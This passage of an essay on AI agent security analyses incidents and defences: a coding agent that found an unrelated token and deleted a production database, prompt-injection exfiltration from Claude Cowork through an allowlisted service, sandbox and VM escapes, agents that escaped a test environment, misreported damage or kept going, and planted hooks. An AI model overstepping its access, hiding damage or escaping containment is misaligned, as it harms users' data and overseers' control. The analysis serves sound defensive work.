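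Few systems attempt any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included mechanisms for dealing with effects outside the system.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

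The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete production data. A single request removed the volume and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The whole episode took nine seconds. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab replies that users could restrict tokens to a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway's design steered them towards the broadest kind. Railway later recovered all the data.

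Replit's main repair would not have been enough here, because PocketOS already had separate environments. The agent crossed from one to the other with a token that worked in both. Replit's separation is stronger because the platform itself blocks the agent's changes to production. But according to Replit's documentation, some apps use an outside database and store the connection details among the app's secrets. If an agent can read those details, it could presumably do what Cursor's agent did.

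A planning mode would not have helped either, since Crane wanted the task done. Crane also recalls that in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforces its planning mode.

A delay before deletion would have prevented the loss, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. At least one other customer had lost a volume this way, on April 13, and a Railway employee explained in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to every deletion route and delayed the deletion of backups as well. This safeguard would have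 worked whichever token the agent had used and whatever led it to delete the volume.

The recovery came too late to help that Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### What engineers had already done by hand

In January 2017 a GitLab engineer trying to repair a standby database server deleted the data on the live one by mistake. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and GitLab lost about six hours of data. The later cases involved much the same confusion of two environments and untested backups. A tired engineer with Lemkin's shared database or Crane's token could have done equal damage.

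Abdelwahab argues that a person, unlike an agent, knows why they are running a command, understands that "production" and "staging" mean different things, and stops to ask for help after a mistake. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part, and the GitLab engineer also understood the difference but still picked the wrong server. The claim about stopping after a mistake has better support. Where reports recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. A user who relies on the agent to say whether data is gone, as Lemkin did at first, may not look for the backup.

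Newer models still make such mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

The search for a token seems newer. An engineer who lacked permission to delete a disk would more likely have asked a colleague than searched unrelated files for a credential that happened to work. Railway's interface was also designed for callers such as deployment scripts, which delete a volume only if someone has already written that step into them, so a confirmation would mostly have been a nuisance. Cursor's agent used the same interface, but it had decided on the deletion only moments before making the request.

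## Claude Cowork: data leaving a working sandbox through an approved address

Like the PocketOS token, a list of approved network addresses can permit more than people realize until an agent uses it. In January 2026, researchers showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send a user's files to a stranger while its sandbox enforced all its rules. The files left through Anthropic's own service, which the rules had to allow.

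The leak tests assumption 5, that a program can do its job with little access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, and that such access had since become routine. Anthropic separates the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while wider access keeps raising the possible damage. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected damage would still rise tenfold. This hypothetical case shows why Anthropic wants a hard limit on the damage as well as better behaviour.

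### A container, a sandbox and a virtual machine

Anthropic sets that limit differently in each of its three main products. In claude.ai, its chat service, the code Claude writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Software called gVisor handles the container's system calls, so the code has little direct contact with the server's kernel. The container's files disappear when the session ends, and nothing runs on the user's computer. Anthropic's security work for this product was therefore mostly the conventional work of protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

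Anthropic calls the blast radius of this design minimal, which is fair for the user's computer, but a chat account can also hold private information. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a demonstration from October 2025 in which injected instructions made Claude copy the user's previous conversation into the container and send it out.

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine because a coding agent would be of limited use without the developer's files and tools. Its optional sandbox restricts file writes and network access but lets the agent read files outside the project folder. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or an approval from a tired user, can cause that process to run a command without the restrictions.

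Most Cowork users are not programmers, and Anthropic concluded that they shouldn't have to judge shell commands. It therefore put Cowork in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own Linux kernel and file system. Anthropic said in May that the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder appear inside the VM, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete files. The second option would prevent some accidents like Replit's, but an agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

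| Design | What the agent can reach | What it can do | What a failure could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container (claude.ai) | Session files, connected services, approved addresses | Run code and create documents | The session's data; in the worst case, Anthropic's servers or other customers |
| Sandbox (Claude Code) | Files the developer can read; only the project folder for writing | Edit, build and test software | The project, or anything in the developer's account if a command runs outside the sandbox |
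| Virtual machine (Cowork) | The selected folder, connected services, approved addresses | Run code and edit the user's documents | The selected folder and whatever the connected services hold |

The VM offers the strongest separation of any design that works on the user's own files, but Anthropic soon had to loosen it. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the VM, so no outside process could grant it an exception. But when the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software, because some of them have to connect to a database or another process on the computer.

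Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the VM still controls the code Claude runs. That seems right for code, but Claude also reads and writes files and fetches web pages without running code. In local sessions, these actions now depend on permission checks in the desktop application instead of the VM.

Isolation also hides the agent's activity from the people responsible for the computer. Companies install software to monitor programs on employees' machines, but it can't detect what happens inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

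Cowork has since moved again, and sessions now run in the cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Each session runs in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic's servers destroy when the session ends. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on a device before October 6, 2026 still run locally. A cloud session can open local files through the desktop app, but only in folders the user has connected, and Anthropic's servers then process those files. Cowork's design now resembles the claude.ai container, with a controlled connection to the user's machine.

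### Why the destination check let the files through

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the security company's demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and gives Claude another document that supposedly explains how to analyse them but contains hidden instructions. Claude follows these instructions and uploads a loan estimate, including parts of social security numbers, to the researchers' own Anthropic account. Cowork never asks for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same vulnerability in a second test.

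Cowork's default settings allowed web traffic only to a list of approved domains, so that injected instructions could not send data wherever an attacker liked (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's service was on this egress allowlist because Cowork can't function without it.

The network proxy, the program that all of Cowork's outgoing traffic passed through, checked only a request's destination, not the key sent with it, the action requested or the content. Anthropic's service stores files for everyone who has an account, and the key determines whose account receives a file. Because the upload went to the same destination as Cowork's ordinary traffic, no list of allowed destinations could have stopped it without also blocking that traffic.

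Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the VM. The proxy inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere.

| Request from inside the VM | Destination check alone | With the credential check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to Claude, with the session's token | allowed | allowed |
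| Upload to Anthropic, with the session's token | allowed | allowed, into the user's own account |
| Upload to Anthropic, with a stranger's key | allowed | refused |
| Upload to an unlisted server | refused | refused |

The stranger's key was valid, so Anthropic's servers had no reason to reject it. The servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. Only the VM can identify which session a request comes from and which token belongs to that session, so Anthropic put the check there. However, code that takes over the VM may be able to interfere with the check. In cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces the list of destinations from outside the sandbox.

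Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". It had treated the list as a set of addresses that Claude could safely contact. Each entry lets the agent use every function available at that address, so allowing Anthropic's service also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Hardy's capabilities were narrower than an allowlist entry, since each token covered a single file.

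The industry group CoSAI similarly distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, the limits on an agent for a gym specified which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

A credential check works well for Anthropic's service because Anthropic issues the tokens and the user's own account is private. Other addresses are harder to secure. The default list for claude.ai in October 2025 also included GitHub and several package registries, and according to Embrace The Red, some of these might permit similar leaks. On a site where people publish things, an agent could use the user's own credentials to post a file where others can read it. To prevent that, the proxy would also have to check the action, and perhaps the content.

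### A gap reported before Cowork existed

Embrace The Red had already reported the gap in claude.ai on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. The researcher objected that the default network settings were at fault, and wrote: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Five days later, Anthropic agreed that such leaks were in scope and said it had closed the report because of a process mistake.

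The first classification may have delayed the fix by suggesting the wrong one, a model that obeys fewer hidden instructions. Embrace The Red instead proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is essentially what Anthropic later built. Cowork still launched in January with the gap open. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that by January 16 Anthropic had acknowledged the problem and was updating the VM.

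Until then, users mainly had Anthropic's advice to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" and to keep sensitive files away from Cowork. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops. To follow the advice, office workers had to notice what professional testers had mostly missed in Claude Code's approval prompts.

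Any program running in that VM, including one written by a person, could have leaked the files by sending a request to Anthropic's service with somebody else's key. Lampson's bill is the same kind of channel, since the customer can't block it and has to control what goes into it. Cowork changed how an attacker gets a program to run. An attacker would normally have to get hostile code onto the user's machine or tamper with code already there. PromptArmor needed only a document that the user wanted Claude to read, and Claude issued the upload command itself.

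### The pasted prompt

In the Cowork leak, Claude had to be able to read the stolen file because its job was to analyse it. In Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a researcher's prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. By contrast with the Cowork case, none of the plausible setup work in that prompt seems to have required the credentials to leave the machine.

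All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 24 successes show that this prompt worked reliably, not that about 96% of such prompts would work.

Since the request came from the user, only limits on files or network traffic could have stopped the theft. Blocking either the reading or the sending would have been enough, and the three designs would have done this in different ways:

- In the claude.ai container, the file would not have been there, because the container has no access to the user's disk.
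- Claude Code's sandbox, had it been on, would have let Claude read the file but blocked the connection.
- Cowork's VM should have hidden the file, unless the user had connected the folder that contained it.

These protections would have worked even if Claude had been convinced that the request was proper. But the network limit blocks only addresses that aren't on its approved list. If Claude had been prompted to send the credentials to an approved address, as in the Cowork leak, only keeping the file out of reach would have protected them.

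This gives assumption 5 a more useful form for agents. An agent's job as a whole may need wide access, but most jobs don't need every file on the machine, and hiding the rest has little downside. Protecting the files that the job does need requires controlling where their contents can go.

After the exercise, a researcher shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a unique marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

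### Which parts have held since May 2026

Because of these failures, Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components. The hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process can make) had all been dependable, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Mature tools have the advantage of having survived years of attacks.

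Researchers have published several more flaws in Cowork since then, and most fit the lesson. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes one in the Windows version that researchers could exploit without breaking the hypervisor. An Anthropic service passed commands from the desktop application to the VM and checked only that they came from a program signed by Anthropic. It then accepted whatever the program requested, including full administrator rights inside the VM and an exemption from the allowlist. It also relied on the program to stay within its own session.

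Anthropic replied that this did not qualify as a vulnerability, since an attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. The argument has some force, because someone who can already run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without Cowork. But the attacker also gains a place to work that the company's monitoring software can't inspect, which an ordinary program on the same computer would not offer.

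Anthropic's own code had two more flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44470* covers the same Windows service, which ran with the highest system rights and did not check that the folder holding the VM's files was a real folder. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* reports that the Mac version checked that the VM's disk image was present and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. Someone who could already run code as the user could change the image, and Cowork would accept the altered image every time it started.

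The hardest case for Anthropic's account is SharedRoot, which Accomplish AI disclosed on July 23. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the VM had write access to the Mac's whole file system, not only the folder the user had selected. Only the VM's administrator account was supposed to have this access, but a flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary session become the administrator. The agent could then read login keys and cloud credentials across the Mac. Accomplish AI estimated that this had exposed about 500,000 users. SOCRadar found no confirmed criminal use of the flaw.

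So the statement that nothing else on the host was visible was true for an ordinary process in the VM, but not for one that had taken control of the VM. Anthropic had written that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover, but those two did not protect the rest of the Mac's files. Unlike the Windows flaw, SharedRoot did not require an attacker to be on the machine already. The researchers started a new session, connected a folder and sent one short message.

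The hypervisor withstood this attack too, in that it shared exactly what Anthropic had configured it to share. But the Linux kernel failed, though it is about as mature and heavily tested as software gets, and the seccomp filter evidently didn't prevent the attack either. Anthropic's claim is therefore accurate for the hypervisor in these cases, and none of the reports involves gVisor, but mature components are not always dependable. When one fails, the damage depends on how much the designers have let an attacker reach from there.

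Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that the researchers proposed sharing only the connected folders. The same kernel flaw would then have given the agent control of the VM but access to few new files. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw by mid-June, before the disclosure. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" without a direct fix, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this route.

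Moving to the cloud doesn't remove every route to the user's computer, though. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the desktop app. A malicious browser extension with control of the claude.ai page could use Dispatch to run code on the user's machine, or on another machine signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that Cowork sessions share the underlying design. Checking whose credential is in use would not help here, because the extension acts through the user's own account.

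### Whether strong isolation is enough

In all of these cases, people found the flaws or directed the attack, but the model itself might also find a way out. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. It observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a hostile process. A kernel has to handle any system call a process may send, whether the process is malicious or just faulty. Likewise, the software around an agent should withstand any request the model may make, whether the cause is an injected instruction, a mistake or a goal that the model's developers did not intend. The paper does assume, however, that the operating system, the isolation software and the reference monitor work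 correctly, that no action bypasses them, and that they enforce the right policy.

Critics doubt that those assumptions will hold against a capable model. Schneier (2026) writes "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits. The tester had suspected that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber would break out of an ordinary VM, and found that it did so often enough to remove all doubt. The explanation given is that "there is simply too much attack surface", meaning too many features that a program inside the VM can reach and try to exploit, including even a simulated display.

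The two positions are closer than they seem. Trail of Bits tested an off-the-shelf VM with a model that is good at breaking into systems, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends small, purpose-built components over general ones. Suppose a boundary has n features an agent can reach, each with an independent probability p of containing a flaw the agent can find and use. The chance that at least one lets the agent out is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

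| Features the agent can reach | Weaker agent (p = 1%) | Stronger agent (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | almost 100% |

The probabilities are invented and real flaws are not independent, but the table illustrates each side's reasoning. A more capable model raises p, and designers can respond by lowering n or by finding the flaws first. In this example, cutting the number of features from 20 to 5 roughly offsets the stronger agent. However, many features exist because the agent needs them. Cowork's shared folder, connectors and link to Anthropic all make it useful, but they also add to n.

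The dispute became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Anthropic has since found similar incidents of its own. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have largely treated the events as a crisis for alignment, the effort to give models the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that reading and a purely technical one.

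*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI had applied established principles incompletely, so the incident doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective. The restrictions did not cover every path out of the environment, which violates complete mediation. The agents could also use their access for more than its intended purpose, which violates least privilege, and information passed between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

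This diagnosis is convincing, but it is too easy to make. People can describe almost any escape afterwards as a failure to apply some principle fully, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show that anyone can apply the principles fully. It would be more convincing if people had used the principles to find the gap beforehand. That happened with the Cowork leak, where Embrace The Red identified both the fault and the fix months before Anthropic released the product.

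The paper's better argument is that removing a permission never makes a previously blocked action possible, provided the enforcement works and the policy's meaning stays the same. Retraining a model, by contrast, can improve its behaviour in one situation and worsen it in another. Defenders can also check a written policy against a specification, but they can test a model only on attacks that somebody has thought of.

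The VM's strength did not matter in the Cowork leak. Haiku did not have to defeat any protection, and the loan estimate would have reached the same account even from a flawless VM. The boundary had been left open even to a weak model, though critics of isolation can fairly say that better models will find more ways through boundaries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would handle such cases with information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where the labelled data may go. The paper concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it relies on large, general-purpose services, and that nobody yet knows how to adapt an agent's policy safely as its needs emerge during a task.

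## Project settings files: when an agent's output runs outside the sandbox

In the Cowork leak, documents left the sandbox over a network connection that the agent needed. A coding agent also needs a folder to write in, and the developer's other programs use that folder from outside the sandbox. Some project files contain commands that those programs run automatically. An agent can therefore follow every sandbox rule and still determine what runs on the developer's machine afterward. This breaks assumption 6, that what a program leaves behind does not later run with greater rights.

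### Settings that contain commands

| Kind of file | Ordinary use | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | Compiles and tests the project | The build tool, or a CI server |
| Editor task | Starts a build from a menu | The code editor |
| Hook | Runs a command at a set moment, such as before each commit | Git, or the software around an agent |
| Interpreter path | Names the copy of Python to use | The editor's Python extension |
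| Helper-server settings | Start a small program that gives an agent extra tools | The software around the agent |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make sure code is tidy before every commit. The agent sensibly writes a Git hook, which the sandbox allows because the file is in the project folder. At the next commit, Git runs the hook under the developer's account, with the developer's keys and network access. Git also runs any other command that a mistake or an injected instruction has added to the hook.

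The sandbox creates the difference in rights between an agent and the hooks it writes. An unsandboxed agent can already run commands as the developer, so it gains little by writing a hook. Claude Code's optional sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic explains that hooks, local helper servers and the command that fills in the status line run with the user's full access. If a sandboxed session can write to the settings files that define these, it can leave behind hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch.

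Build files cause the same problem. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a research project in which the compiler may read certain source files but the agent may not. If the agent can edit the build files, it can make the compiler print a protected file. The paper therefore counts the build files among the parts that must be trusted, along with the operating system's kernel.

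A human-written installer could also plant a hook, but most installers have no reason to edit a project's hooks and build scripts. Coding agents edit them routinely, so forbidding such edits disrupts more legitimate work.

### What Claude Code did before asking for trust

The first time someone runs Claude Code in a folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request, and the repository contains a settings file that defines a hook. Events then happened in the wrong order:

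1. The developer started Claude Code in the folder.
2. Claude Code read the project's settings.
3. It ran the hook.
4. It asked whether the developer trusted the folder.

By step 4, it was too late to refuse. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an official notice about one flaw of this type, notes that the user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. This requirement limits the flaw, but reviewing a stranger's code is a normal reason to start Claude Code in such a folder.

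Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running anything in the project's settings. Reading had to wait too, because some settings can do harm without a hook. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) dates two such fixes. On September 22, 2025, Anthropic stopped helper servers from starting before the user approved them. On December 28, it stopped Claude Code from contacting Anthropic's service before the user accepted the trust prompt. Those requests carried the user's key, and a project's settings could redirect them.

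The three months between these repairs suggest that holding back one feature at a time is unreliable. Zed, another code editor, takes the simpler approach of not parsing a project's settings until the user trusts the project. Neither approach helps when no user is present to answer the trust question. Claude Code skips that question when it runs non-interactively, so whoever sets up the run has to decide beforehand which folders are safe.

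The model played no part in the direct case, because the hook ran before the model had done any work. Check Point, where Donenfeld and Vanunu found their flaws, argues that AI tools have extended the risk from running untrusted code to opening untrusted projects. Editors already had this problem. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) describes a vulnerability involving ESLint, a JavaScript checker that ran as soon as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) loaded a project.

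### Why editors ask only once

VS Code's developers first responded to such flaws with a separate prompt for each risky feature. Users had to answer several slightly different questions about the same project, and every new vulnerability added another. The developers then tried a discreet notification that users could answer at any time. Testers ignored it, and when features stayed off, they thought they had broken the editor. So in 2021 VS Code began asking a single question when users opened a folder: whether they trusted its authors. Dias explains that the editor can't detect whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user often knows. He says users who answer yes won't be bothered again.

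VS Code has since returned to something closer to the discreet version. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in a restricted mode with a banner, and agents, tasks and debugging stay off until the user trusts the folder. IBM's coding tool Bob, described in *Workspace trust*, also asks once per folder whether to trust it and saves the answer. In both tools, trusting a parent folder covers everything inside it, including projects the user downloads there later.

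The evidence on approval prompts supports asking rarely. But a single approval cannot cover the files an agent writes, because in VS Code the agent does not run until the user has approved the folder. The user judged the people whose files were already there. The agent adds its files later, and they may reflect text by anyone whose work it has read.

Claude Code's startup flaws were different because the hostile file was already in the folder, and the developer could have refused it if asked at the right time. Here the developer may have been right to say yes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published for the company Pillar Security, reports that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could get past their restrictions, in almost every case by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

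Colleagues also add files after the user has answered the editor's trust prompt, so the answer is partly a prediction that later files will be safe. That prediction is safer when the user knows the people adding them, especially if the team reviews changes before merging. An agent can write an editor task mid-session, and the editor may run it before anyone has reviewed it.

### The gap between checking something and using it

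Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use." A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. In the classic version, another process swaps a file in the instant between the check and the use, but with a trusted folder the gap can last for months.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Rashidi finds the same weakness behind several groups of papers on coding agents and summarises it as "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi also classifies Claude Code's startup flaws as a race between check and use. They fit that description only loosely, because the use came before the check and reversing the order fixed them. When an agent changes a file in a trusted folder, the check already comes before the use, so reordering would not help and the program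 has to check again.

Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review study this gap directly, and both cover the reverse situation, in which an agent checks a file or web page that then changes before the agent acts on it. In one of them, *Mind the Gap*, three defences together reduced the share of runs with such an error from 12% to 8%.

A stricter design would tie the user's approval to a file's contents, as Jupyter's notebook signatures do, so that any change cancels it. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a similar check for some helper servers, in which the editor can prompt the user again when a server's configuration changes. But servers defined in the project's own files inherit the folder's trust, and an agent working in the project can edit those files most easily.

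### Protecting settings files from the agent

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats write protection for an application's configuration files as mandatory. An agent may not modify them even if the user approves, so anyone who wants a change has to make it by hand. That is reasonable for files that rarely change, but it would also prevent agents from helping to set up hooks and helper servers, which is help that people often want.

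The rule also needs a list of files. Anthropic names ten protected directories and more than thirty protected files, including Git's data, shell startup scripts and the settings of several package managers. Depending on the mode, Claude Code may ask the user about a write to one of these or send the write to the classifier. In some cases the user can allow edits to Claude's settings folder for the rest of the session. NVIDIA advises against any remembered approval, because an attacker can exploit a permission the user granted for a good reason.

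Anthropic's list leaves out the Makefile and package.json, the file where JavaScript projects list their libraries and build commands. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a coding agent that asks before it edits package.json and other build files. Adding a library normally requires editing package.json, so Snowflake's users presumably see prompts for routine work, while Claude Code's users avoid those prompts and accept more risk. No list can eliminate this tradeoff, because protecting every file that some program might run would rule out much of the work people give to coding agents.

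Write protection can have its own gap between check and use. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox that confines the whole Claude Code process and blocks writes to Git hooks and several settings files. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, so it does not cover a repository that the session creates or downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review what the session created.

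Blocking these writes also stops Git from merging or switching versions when it has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, which gives a user who wants to finish the merge a reason to give up the protection.

### Running helper programs under the same limits

Developers can restrict the programs that act on the files instead of protecting the files themselves. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor, along with any hooks and helper servers it starts. A planted hook would still run, but with no more access than the agent had. This restores assumption 6 on that machine, and nobody has to work out in advance which files contain commands.

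Sandboxing can break tools that need access to the rest of the computer. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox and most database clients can't connect, and similar problems led the company to move Cowork's local connectors out of Cowork's virtual machine. A user can exempt a command from the sandbox, but if that command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

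The limits also apply only on the developer's own machine. Once the project's files reach a colleague's machine or a CI server, the same tools there will run them with whatever access those tools have.

### Recording which files the agent wrote

Cohen and colleagues want tools to record whether each file came from the user, the original repository or an agent. An editor could then apply the user's one trust decision to files written by people and ask again only before running anything an agent wrote. This would correct the mistake in workspace trust more precisely than the other remedies. However, Pillar sells a product that keeps such records, so it has an interest in recommending them.

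The record has to include every write. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the editor's list of changes misses some changes that agents make through commands and scripts. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) avoids this problem by denying the agent direct access to its project folder. A separate program, the broker, performs and records every read and write instead. The paper acknowledges that letting the agent read the folder directly would be faster.

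A single label for a whole file can also be too coarse, since people may have written most of package.json and an agent only one line. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) measured a related problem with secrecy labels. Labelling whole configuration files as secret produced a 10% false alarm rate, because these files often mix passwords with harmless values such as port numbers. The paper's system therefore labels each setting separately. Labelling each setting by author could also work in a settings file, but it would be harder in a build script, where the effect of one line depends on the others.

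In a project that an agent built from scratch, the record would list the agent as the author of nearly everything. The editor would then have to prompt the user about almost every file it runs, and workspace trust was meant to end that constant prompting.

### Discarding the environment after each task

Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless suggests the blunter remedy of deleting everything when the task is done. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* destroys its sandbox after every tool run. NVIDIA would also accept rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly. Either method removes altered interpreters, planted startup scripts and leftover passwords, even if nobody noticed them.

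The next task then starts without the packages and partial builds that the last one left. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model, but reinstalling a large project's packages for every small fix could take longer than the fix. Anthropic says Claude can do less in claude.ai's temporary containers partly because they have no lasting workspace.

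The agent's work has to be kept even if its sandbox is deleted. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs agents in small virtual machines, points out that handing back the work can also change files that nobody has reviewed, including the definitions of CI jobs that run when the developer next uploads the project. Deleting the sandbox doesn't undo those changes.

A developer could combine the remedies by running the agent in a temporary environment, accepting its work as a set of changes, and holding back any change to a known settings file until someone has read it. This would require far less reading than approving every command. It would still miss a harmful command in an ordinary build script, which the developer may well run minutes after accepting the work.

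## CaMeL: writing the program before untrusted data is read

The remedies so far limit what an agent's code can reach or check what it leaves behind. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead has a model write the whole program from the user's request before the agent opens any file, email or web page that a stranger might have written. If this works, the first three assumptions hold again: the program stays the same while it runs, it comes from the user's request alone, and nothing the agent reads later can change who is directing the work.

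### A report for someone named in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to Bob, whose address is in the notes of the last meeting. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of CaMeL that would handle this. The first model, the planner, receives the request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

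```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes, EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("quarterly-report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner never sees the notes or the address. A second, quarantined model reads the notes. It has no tools and must answer in the form the program specifies, in this case an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

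The interpreter also applies information-flow control. It gives every value a label that records the value's sources and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access. In this example they might be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Everyone who could edit the notes | Everyone at the meeting |
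| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `report` | The user | The user, Bob and one other colleague |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call. Suppose the policy for sending email requires every recipient to already have permission to read the attachment. Bob has permission to read the report, so the policy allows the email and the report is sent.

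Now suppose someone has written an instruction in the notes to send the company's passwords to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it can't call tools. The program has no line that opens a password file, so at worst the quarantined model returns a wrong address or none.

A false address is harder to handle because the attacker doesn't have to inject an instruction. If the notes give the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model will return it and the program will run exactly as the planner wrote it. Only the labels can help, because they record who may read the report. The attacker is not a permitted reader, so the policy blocks the email.

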